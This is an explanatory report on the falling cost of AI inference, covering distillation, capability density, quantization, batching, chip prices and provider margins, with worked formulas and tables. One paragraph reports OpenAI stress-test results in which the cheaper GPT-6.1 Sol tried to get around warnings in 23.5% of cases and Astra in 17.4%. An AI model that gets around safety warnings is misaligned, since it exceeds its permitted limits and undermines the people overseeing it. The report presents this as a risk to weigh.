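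Denain agrees that harder tasks often require more steps and can be expensive at first, but he disagrees that they stay expensive. Ord also examined how cost varies with the length of task that AI can complete, but only for models that were among the best when they were released. His comparison can't show how much cheaper the same task becomes once smaller models can do it, tokens cost less to produce and models reason more concisely.

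Denain gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. The cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Denain's overall estimate, which he calls very rough, is that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, software that costs $50,000 when an AI can first build it would cost $500 two years later.

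In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold but the cost fell only threefold, so each token must have cost almost three times as much. A buyer who looked only at the price per token would have thought AI was getting more expensive. If copies of both models write at the same speed, the same hourly budget pays for only about a third as many copies of GPT-5.2 as of the other model. But each copy finishes a problem 8.6 times as fast, so together they solve about three times as many problems. A lower cost per task therefore lets a budget pay for more human-equivalent workers, even if the number of copies stays the same or falls.

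Denain also doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts have only a few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better training methods could change the slope too. In one comparison he cites, one method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as fast as another, although the comparison used much less computing power than OpenAI did. These objections weaken Ord's estimate, but they don't show that the returns are good.

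Denain lists several reasons why his rate might not last. Below some size, a model may be too small to work well as a general agent, however carefully a developer trains it on a larger model's outputs. Models trained this way also seem more brittle, and they do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured savings may be larger than the savings on real work.

Denain's reply is convincing for a buyer who needs a fixed level of performance, if benchmark costs resemble the costs of real work. It is less convincing for a buyer who always wants the newest capability, because each new record is expensive at first.

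### Progress on a fixed budget

For a buyer between these extremes, who spends the same amount on each task every year and takes the best result it can buy, both trends matter. Suppose the cost of a new record rises *g*-fold a year, and the cost of matching any existing record falls *f*-fold a year. The best result within the buyer's budget then advances at a fraction of the speed of the record:

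**relative speed = ln *f* / (ln *f* + ln *g*)**

If *f* is 10 and *g* is 3, the buyer advances about two thirds as fast as the record, and makes in three years the progress that the best models make in two. If *f* is 5 and *g* is 18, the buyer advances about a third as fast. In both cases, the buyer keeps improving but falls further behind each year.

In the MIT regressions, GPQA Diamond scores on the price-performance frontier rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 with cost held constant. A model that starts at 50% would reach about 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. About half of the progress was therefore associated with higher spending. Holding cost constant lowered the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2 on the AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the improvement on those benchmarks did not depend on spending more. The researchers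 suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of inference, which would count against Ord's first claim.

On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant made no difference to the rate of progress among the seven record-setting models. This weakens the result from the larger sample but doesn't overturn it, because seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of spending. It remains unclear how much the records themselves depended on cost.

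Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the same question using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Redwood counted only results where the ratio of the AI's cost to the human cost was below a set limit. Stricter limits excluded some models, but enough recent ones met even the strictest limit that time horizons still doubled around every three months. Longer horizons therefore did not depend on AI becoming more expensive relative to people.

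The cost per task can still rise. A task that takes a person eight times as long costs about eight times as much in wages, so under a constant ratio the AI may cost eight times as much too. Redwood Research also notes that, among tasks of the same length, AI systems may succeed mostly on those they can do cheaply. The measured ratios would then be lower than for a normal mix of work, and an employer who gave AI every task of that length could pay considerably more.

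## How smaller models come to match larger ones

A fixed capability gets cheaper partly because developers find ways to reach the same score with smaller models, meaning models with fewer parameters. In December 2024, Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at $0.12 per million tokens with only 14 billion parameters. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but outside estimates put it many times higher.

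### Why a smaller model is cheaper to run

To produce a token, a chip multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter:

**operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters**

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token. In a conventional ("dense") model, that means all of them.

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, spends 40% of that capacity on useful work and rents for $2 an hour. Two dense models would compare as follows:

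| Quantity | 400 billion parameters | 40 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 800 billion | 80 billion |
| Chip time per million tokens | 33 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Chip cost per million tokens | $1.11 | $0.11 |

If copies of both models generate text at the same speed, the same chips can run about ten times as many copies of the smaller one. This estimate is approximate because it leaves out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text, and the time a chip spends fetching weights from memory.

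### Distillation

Distillation is the training of a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the original form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. For each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability *p* to every token that could come next, and the student assigns its own probability *q*. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

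**loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)**

The sum runs over all tokens, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "The forecast for tomorrow is", and the teacher gives 70% to "rain", 25% to "snow" and 5% to "hail". A student that gives 50%, 25% and 25% has a loss of 0.90, while a perfect match would give 0.75. Ordinary training would use only the word that came next. If that was "rain", the student would learn to raise the probability of "rain", but not that "snow" is five times as likely as "hail". The teacher's probabilities therefore contain more information per token of text.

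This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies often don't sell, and is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens. Training on sampled reasoning traces has neither limitation. The teacher writes step-by-step solutions to many problems, the developer discards those with wrong final answers, and the student learns to predict the remaining solutions token by token, as in ordinary training.

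In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, while the distilled models with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 69.7% and 55.5%. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a model with 32 billion parameters, without a teacher. That model scored 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for a distilled model of the same size. At least with DeepSeek's methods, small models learned much more easily from a strong model's solutions than by discovering solutions themselves.

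Distillation requires an existing teacher model, so it makes an existing capability cheaper but does not necessarily help create the next one. This may partly explain why the cost of matching a performance record falls so quickly while the cost of setting one rises.

### Longer training and better data

A developer can also make up for a smaller model by training it on more text. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, describe a model's prediction error, or loss, as the sum of two terms:

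**loss = a / N^α + b / D^β**

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other four values come from fitting the equation to test models. A smaller *N* raises the first term, and a larger *D* can compensate by lowering the second.

In a hypothetical example, both exponents are one third, which is close to common estimates. A model with 80 billion parameters has a loss of 0.30, with 0.10 from its limited size and 0.20 from its limited data. The table shows what smaller models would need to match it. Training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is about 6 × *N* × *D*.

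| Parameters | Loss from size | Loss from data | Training tokens | Training compute | Operations per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1× | 1× | 160 billion |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8× | 1× | 20 billion |
| 5 billion | 0.25 | 0.05 | 72× | 4.5× | 10 billion |

Reducing the parameter count from 80 to 10 billion cuts the cost of each output token to an eighth without raising the training cost. A further cut to 5 billion only halves the cost per token again, and it makes training 4.5 times as expensive. At 3 billion parameters, the loss from size alone is about 0.30, so practically no amount of the same data would let the model match the larger one.

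Developers accept very long training runs to keep a model small. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. A common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter.

A model needs fewer training tokens when the data is better. Developers improve the data by removing duplicates and low-quality pages and by adding explanations and exercises written by stronger models, which is a form of distillation. Better data and training methods can also change *a* and *b*, so a model size that is too small today may be large enough later.

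### Using part of the model for each token

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router chooses a few experts, and the model skips the rest. The router learns during training which experts work best for which tokens. The experts don't correspond neatly to subjects such as law or chemistry.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion per token. In most layers, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and another expert is always active. A token therefore takes about 74 billion operations, compared with 1.3 trillion for a dense model of the same total size.

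Using only some experts for each token saves arithmetic but not memory. The next token may need different experts, so the operator has to keep all 671 billion parameters in memory. A large provider can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of simultaneous requests. Someone running one request at a time on a home computer can't, so a small dense model is more practical for them.

### Reasoning in fewer tokens

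A model of any size costs less to use if it reaches the answer in fewer tokens. One method is to include length in the reward during reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, minus 0.1 for every 10,000 tokens. A correct solution then earns 0.95 if it takes 5,000 tokens and 0.70 if it takes 30,000, so training favours the shorter one. If the penalty is too high, the model may learn to stop before solving hard problems.

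Denain, of Epoch AI, gives the example of Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. He also notes that models are getting better at solving problems in a single pass, without writing out any steps. But if that ability depends on larger models, shorter reasoning may require more expensive tokens.

This trade-off also appears in tests of current models. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at maximum effort, while the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. Extra turns can cancel out a lower price per token. In July 2026, OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three versions: Luna, Terra and Sol, from cheapest to most expensive. For every effort level of Terra, Artificial Analysis found a setting of Luna or Sol that was either better at no extra cost or equally good for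 less.

### How fast models are shrinking

Xiao and colleagues combined the effects of better data, longer training and better design in a measure they call capability density:

**density = effective parameters / actual parameters**

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model, trained on one trillion tokens, would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count, so a model with 3 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2.

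To find the effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted the loss equation above to the results. These models scored little better than chance on the benchmarks, so the researchers used stronger open models to estimate how loss translates into scores. They could then convert any model's score to a loss, and that loss to a number of parameters.

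They applied this method to 29 open base models (models not further trained as assistants), using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density on the market doubled about every 3.3 months, which is a 12-fold increase per year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral 7B, matched it with 35% as many parameters. The researchers called this trend the "densing law" and found that density grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT.

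For dense models, a 12-fold rise in density means one-twelfth as many operations per token at the same score. Emberson and Roodman found a similar fall in the cost per task, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Density doesn't account for reasoning tokens, chips or profit margins, and the density study ended before reasoning models became common. Its reference curve also extends far beyond the small models used to fit it, and any model tuned to the benchmarks would appear denser than it is.

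Compressing an existing model made it cheaper to run but usually lowered its density, or capability per parameter. Xiao and colleagues found this drop in density by comparing models with versions that developers had shrunk by distillation or pruning (removing weights that seem unimportant). The finding predates the DeepSeek results, so it may not apply to distillation on reasoning traces.

### Training compute is not inference cost

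Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the training compute language models need to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate covers only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, Ho and other colleagues also directly identified the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The yearly reduction in this compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. They put these results in an appendix because they had few suitable models and thought this method less reliable than their main one.

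A similar calculation for models from 2023 to 2025, using composite scores from ten benchmarks, gives a median fall of 16-fold a year across score levels. A weighted average gives almost 60-fold. The rates for individual score levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few models can determine the result.

Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 lowers the average only to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. Critics had suspected that these two models inflated the higher figure, because both took unusually large amounts of compute to train and any efficient successor would make progress look fast by comparison. It is harder to answer the objections that newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and that many of them reason at length before answering. A reasoning model may need less training compute for the same score because it does more inference,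 which its users pay for.

Training compute can rise while inference cost falls, and vice versa. In the example with the loss equation, the model with 5 billion parameters took 4.5 times as much compute to train as the largest model, but a sixteenth as much per token to run.

A model that takes less compute to train can still cost more to use, as two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, so it needs about 1/24 as many operations per token as the older model. Yet providers charged a similar amount per token for both, and the newer model cost more to use because its answers used many more tokens. A 16-fold or 60-fold fall in training compute is therefore a poor guide to how many copies a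 budget can run, though it does let more developers afford to train a model of that level.

### GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises "near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price". This refers to token prices, which for Sol are $2 for input and $10 for output.

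Independent tests largely support the claim. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), Sol scored one point below Astra on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The first two rows of the table come from that article, and the other two are OpenAI's own results, reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*.

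| Test | Sol's score compared with Astra's | Sol's cost per task compared with Astra's |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 1 point lower | 22% ($0.72 against $3.26) |
| Coding Agent Index | 1 point higher | Less than 15% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 2.1 points lower | About 14% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Lower | 23% ($5.47 against $23.80) |

The coding result is for Sol's second-highest effort level. At the highest level, Sol reasoned more and cost more but scored three points lower.

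The gap was larger in OpenAI's safety tests. In a stress test of computer use, Sol failed 4.3% of the time and Astra 2.4%. Sol also tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for Astra. If a buyer replaced one copy of Astra with five of Sol, each doing as much work as the Astra copy did, the computer-use rates would imply about nine times as many failures. Stress tests are designed to provoke failures, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, but a cheaper model can add risk both because buyers run more copies and because each copy fails more often.

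OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of Sol and Astra, so it is unclear how much of Sol's lower price comes from a smaller model. An article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, *OpenAI випустила моделі GPT-6 Sol та Luna*, describes Sol and Luna as more compact than Astra. It also reports that OpenAI halved their prices from the previous generation and attributed the cut to better caching and more efficient inference. Sol may be smaller than Astra, cheaper to serve, sold at a thinner margin, or all of these.

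### What smaller models may lose

Factual knowledge seems much harder to compress than reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports the results of a factual test on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and fits this regression:

**accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months**

Across the models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with about 15 percentage points more accuracy. If density had also doubled every 3.5 months for facts, models of a constant size would have gained about 15 points a year, but they gained about 1.6, which is indistinguishable from zero. Newer models of a given size are better at reasoning than older ones, but they don't seem to recall more facts.

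This may help explain why the price of matching GPT-4 fell much more slowly on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, than on hard mathematics. Phi 4 is an extreme case. In Microsoft's own tests, it beat the much more expensive GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond but correctly answered only 3% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. This is partly because Microsoft trained Phi 4 to decline questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. A search tool can supply many missing facts, but searching uses extra tokens, and the model must first identify when a search is needed.

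Denain thinks distilled models are brittle, meaning that they fail when a task differs from those they were trained on. He cites no experiments, but the view is plausible because a distilled model is trained only on the examples of its teacher model's behaviour that the developer chose. If those examples resemble benchmark questions, the distilled model's score will overstate how well it handles other work.

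Cheaper models sometimes have good average scores but uneven abilities. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. But GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of answering questions about code, because it left out key facts more often. It did slightly better than the more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra on another measure, guessing 55% of the time when it didn't know an answer, compared with 59% for Astra. Since OpenAI doesn't say whether it distilled Sol, neither result is direct evidence about distillation.

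The loss equation partly supports Denain's other concern, that a model can be too small to be a good general agent, because more data can't reduce the loss that comes from a model's size. But the equation doesn't give the limit on how small a capable agent can be, and better training methods can move that limit. Cheap models have so far done well on at least one kind of agentic work. On a coding index in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75 and Sol scored 80, although Luna cost about 80% less per task. Coding is unusually easy to check and to generate training data for, so small models may reach their limit sooner in work that requires broad knowledge or judgement in unfamiliar situations. Once they do, the cost of running such agents can fall only through cheaper computing, more efficient serving, shorter reasoning or lower margins.

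## Cheaper serving, cheaper chips and thinner margins

More efficient serving and better chips lower the cost of producing a token, while thinner margins lower only the price.

### One token through a server

When a request arrives, the server first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. It has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel. For each token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. The server stores these in memory as the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

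The server then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Each token depends on the previous one, so the chip can't produce a conversation's tokens in parallel. For every token, it has to read the model's active weights and the conversation's cache from memory, whereas in prefill it reads the weights once for the whole prompt. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, the model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill.

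Chips calculate much faster than they read memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 terabytes of weights running on 20 H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip in 2022. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips do useful arithmetic only 0.2% of the time.

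This imbalance has grown. From 2012 to 2022, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose only 17-fold (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

### From the price of a chip to the price of a token

The cost of a token depends on the hourly price of the hardware and the number of tokens it produces:

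**cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)**

A server can generate text for many conversations at once, which is called batching. Each time it reads the weights, it produces one token for every conversation in the batch, but it also has to read every conversation's cache. If memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, the speed is:

**tokens per second = conversations × bandwidth / (weights + conversations × cache per conversation)**

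The weights of Llama 3 70B, a dense open-weight model from Meta, take up 140 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. For each token, each of the model's 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 0.33 megabytes. A conversation of 4,000 tokens therefore needs a cache of 1.31 GB.

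Suppose a server has two chips with 160 GB of memory between them, reads 6,000 GB a second and costs $4 an hour. This is close to two H100s at the $2 an hour each assumed in the previous section. With one user, the server reads 141.3 GB for each token, so it produces 42 tokens a second at a cost of $26 per million tokens. The table shows the cost under other arrangements. Conversations are 4,000 tokens long except in the last row.

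| Arrangement | Conversations at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, one user | 1 | 42 | $26 |
| 16-bit weights, memory full | 15 | 564 | $1.97 |
| 8-bit weights, same number of users | 15 | 1,004 | $1.11 |
| 8-bit weights, memory full | 68 | 2,564 | $0.43 |
| 4-bit weights, memory full | 95 | 3,573 | $0.31 |
| 8-bit weights and cache, memory full | 137 | 5,144 | $0.22 |
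| 8-bit weights, 128,000-token conversations | 2 | 78 | $14 |

Real costs are higher because chips also have to communicate with each other and demand varies. A server that is idle half the time costs twice as much per token as one that is always busy.

Arithmetic sets a lower limit on the cost of serving a model. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, the arithmetic for processing a million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model costs about $0.19, however little memory the model needs. The cost of prefill is close to this limit, which helps explain why providers charge less for input than for output. Gundlach, Lynch and two MIT colleagues, who also wrote *The Price of Progress*, found in 2025 that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. This may be because techniques that save arithmetic, and chips that do it faster, help prefill more than decode.

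### Batching

Serving 15 users at once instead of one cuts the cost per token 13-fold and slows each user's text only slightly, from 42 tokens a second to 38. The saving per added user shrinks as the batch grows, because users share the weights but not the caches. Without batching, a hobbyist could pay more than ten times as much per token as a large provider with the same model and hardware.

Providers have to choose between low cost and high speed. A chip produces the most tokens when it serves many users at once, but each user may then wait longer. Tom's Hardware describes this trade-off in an article on InferenceMAX, a benchmark that compares chips and software by their cost per million tokens. Anthropic's pricing follows the same pattern, with a discount for requests that can wait and a surcharge for faster ones.

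### Quantization

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. The memory for the weights, in bytes, is:

**memory = parameters × bits / 8**

The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB at 16 bits, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. In the table, going from 16 to 8 bits cuts the cost by 44% if the number of users stays the same. If the provider fills the freed memory with more conversations, the cost falls by 78%. Going from 8 to 4 bits saves only another 28%, because by then the caches take up more memory than the weights.

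With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. A group of weights might use the values from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 would become 0.2. The errors from simple rounding can add up to a large total, so a method called GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. Patel and Singh report that GPTQ can reduce weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, and takes only a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion parameters.

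Activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, are harder to round. In models above about 6.7 billion parameters, a few activations are often around 100 times larger than the rest. If 8 bits must cover a range from −100 to 100, the steps are about 0.8 wide, and an activation of 0.3 becomes zero. Patel and Singh describe two solutions. One keeps the large activations at higher precision, and the other rescales the numbers so that the weights absorb part of the range.

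If a buyer can check answers and retry, the 4-bit version in the table is cheaper per correct answer unless it lowers the success rate by more than 28%, for example from 60% to below 43%. A buyer who can't check answers would probably tolerate a much smaller loss of accuracy. Price comparisons should also treat a quantized model as a separate option, because it may score lower than the original.

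Quantization can't keep lowering prices for long. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to shrink further.

### Compressing and reusing stored context

Long conversations are expensive because their caches take up so much memory. At 128,000 tokens, the cache for one conversation with Llama 3 70B takes up about 42 GB. The server in the example then has room for only two conversations, and a million tokens cost about $14 instead of $0.43. This matters especially for agents, which may accumulate long records of their work.

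Developers can design models with smaller caches. In the original design, every attention head (a part of a layer that uses information from earlier tokens) has its own keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads per layer, but each group of eight shares one set. Without this sharing, a server using 8-bit weights could hold only eight conversations of 4,000 tokens, and the cost would be $3.56 per million tokens instead of $0.43. DeepSeek's models shrink the cache further by compressing the keys and values. Patel and Singh say this method makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the original design, with comparable or better quality.

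Providers can also reuse a cache of input they have already processed. Suppose an agent works for 20 turns, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. If the server processes the whole history again at every turn, it handles 420,000 input tokens. If it keeps the cache between turns, it handles only the 40,000 new ones. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal price for stored input, so the buyer pays the equivalent of 59,000 tokens, about a seventh of the full charge (ignoring any extra charge for storing them). The provider has to store the cache between turns.

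### Drafting with a small model

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts the draft up to the first token it rejects, then supplies one token itself. With the right acceptance rule, the final text has the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone, so quality does not drop.

If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, and the small model drafts *k* tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is:

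**tokens per pass = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)**

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, each pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. If drafting a token takes 5% as long as an ordinary pass of the large model, drafting four adds 20% to the time per pass, and text appears 2.8 times as fast.

Speculative decoding works because a server with one user has plenty of unused arithmetic capacity, but a full server has much less. With 68 conversations at 8-bit weights, checking five positions in each would take about 60 milliseconds of arithmetic, more than twice the 27 milliseconds of an ordinary pass. The gain in speed would drop from 2.8-fold to about 1.4-fold. Speculative decoding and batching use the same spare capacity, so a provider can't multiply the savings from the two.

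### Better chips and the price of renting them

Nvidia's flagship chips have become much more expensive, but their performance has risen faster than their price. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 $34,000 in 2022, yet the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or roughly 32% growth a year.

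A newer estimate from Epoch AI is based on the chips that companies actually bought. It divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then began roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300 in the table).

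| Chip and year of sale | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 2023 | 0.64 |
| Nvidia H100, 2023 | 0.81 |
| Nvidia GB200, late 2025 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300, late 2025 | 2.33 |
| Google TPU v6e, late 2025 | 5.88 |

Google's chip looks like much better value partly because the table uses the price Google paid its manufacturing partners. A customer who rents one also pays Google's margin.

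These figures measure peak arithmetic, which is a poor guide to decode performance. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated capacity accounting for memory and communication between chips. The capacity of the world's AI chips for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips have therefore improved more for running agents than their peak speeds suggest.

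This improvement requires a lot of expensive high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of it, compared with 141 GB on the H200. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper. The prices of all types of memory then surged in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs for AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

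A shortage can also raise the hourly rent of existing chips. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. At $2 an hour, the owner would earn that back in 13,000 hours, or 18 months of continuous use, before paying for electricity, networking and buildings. But rents depend on what customers will pay, so they can stay well above cost when chips are scarce. If the rent rose from $2 to $3, every cost in the earlier table would rise by half, which would cancel about a year of hardware progress at the 49% rate.

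There were signs of such scarcity in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. This may be one reason Zhu's price index was flat in early 2026, although Zhu's data can't confirm it.

Electricity adds little to the cost of a token. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses around 10 cents of electricity an hour, or 5% of a $2 hourly rent. Cooling and other equipment add to this, but halving the price of electricity would still lower the cost per token by only a few percent. Access to electricity is a bigger problem than its price, because a data centre can't run its chips without enough power.

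### Evidence on margins and subsidies

A provider's gross margin is the share of the price left after paying the cost of serving, so:

**price = cost / (1 − margin)**

If serving a million tokens costs $1, a provider with an 80% margin charges $5. If competition reduces the margin to 50%, the price drops to $2, a 2.5-fold fall without any technical progress. Eliminating the remaining margin would only halve the price, to $1. Shrinking margins can therefore cause a large fall in price, but not one that continues for many years.

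Companies generally don't publish what it costs them to serve a token, so the evidence on margins is mostly indirect. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went to serving customers.

Du infers margins from prices. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1. DeepSeek then released R1 at $0.55. Du argues that if reasoning were inherently expensive, no firm could have sold it profitably at that price, so o1's price must have reflected market power. This is plausible, but R1 may have been much cheaper to run than o1, or DeepSeek may have accepted a loss to win customers.

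Du also finds that the market has become less concentrated, which would normally put pressure on margins. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. For comparison, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. Du had no sales volumes, however, and had to estimate the market shares from other data.

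Some prices may be below cost. A provider can subsidise tokens to gain customers, or sell flat-rate subscriptions that don't cover the cost of serving its heaviest users. A subsidy makes the price fall faster than the cost, and the price can rise again when the subsidy ends. Without cost data, it is hard to distinguish a price cut paid for by investors from one that comes from better technology.

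### How much each cause contributed

*The Price of Progress* divides the fall in the cost of a benchmark score into three factors. The researchers assume that competition keeps the price of open-weight models close to the cost of running them, because anyone can offer them. For models on the price-performance frontier, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 5.3-fold a year overall and 4.6-fold for open-weight models. The researchers attribute the difference to competition:

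**competition = overall fall / open-weight fall = 5.3 / 4.6 ≈ 1.15**

They then divide the open-weight fall by the improvement in hardware to get the contribution of algorithms:

**algorithms = open-weight fall / hardware improvement = 4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2**

Here, "algorithms" means any technical progress other than better chips, including distillation, mixture of experts, shorter reasoning and all the serving techniques above. For the AIME, the open-weight price fell 4.7-fold. The factors multiply to give the total fall, and the percentages show each factor's share of it on a logarithmic scale.

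| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 (70%) | 3.3 (48%) |
| Hardware | 1.43 (21%) | 1.43 (15%) |
| Competition | 1.15 (9%) | 2.5 (37%) |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The researchers seem to have misread their source for the hardware factor. They assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, from $1.00 to $0.70, which gives a factor of 1.43 (1/0.70). But *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) is about performance per dollar, not cost. If performance per dollar rises by 30%, the factor is 1.3 and the cost falls from $1.00 to $0.77.

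The correction makes little difference. With a hardware factor of 1.3, algorithms contribute a factor of 3.5 on GPQA Diamond and 3.6 on the AIME. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49, they contribute 3.1 on both. The competition factor doesn't change, because its calculation leaves out hardware. The error could be larger if peak arithmetic is the wrong measure. If the amount of inference per dollar of chips doubled every year, algorithms would contribute a factor of only about 2.3.

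The choice of models matters much more. When the researchers include models that were never on the frontier, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score falls 3.8-fold overall but only 1.2-fold for open-weight models. By the same method, competition would then account for a factor of 3.1 and algorithms for 0.85, which would mean algorithms got worse. That is hard to believe, given how much smaller models have improved. More likely, many open-weight models outside the frontier were poor value for this test.

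The estimates are uncertain even for frontier models. The 90% interval for algorithms, using the researchers' own hardware factor, is 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on the AIME. The intervals for the overall and open-weight price falls overlap on both benchmarks, so the data don't clearly show that competition contributed anything. But the overall group includes the open-weight models, which makes the two groups more alike and may hide part of competition's effect.

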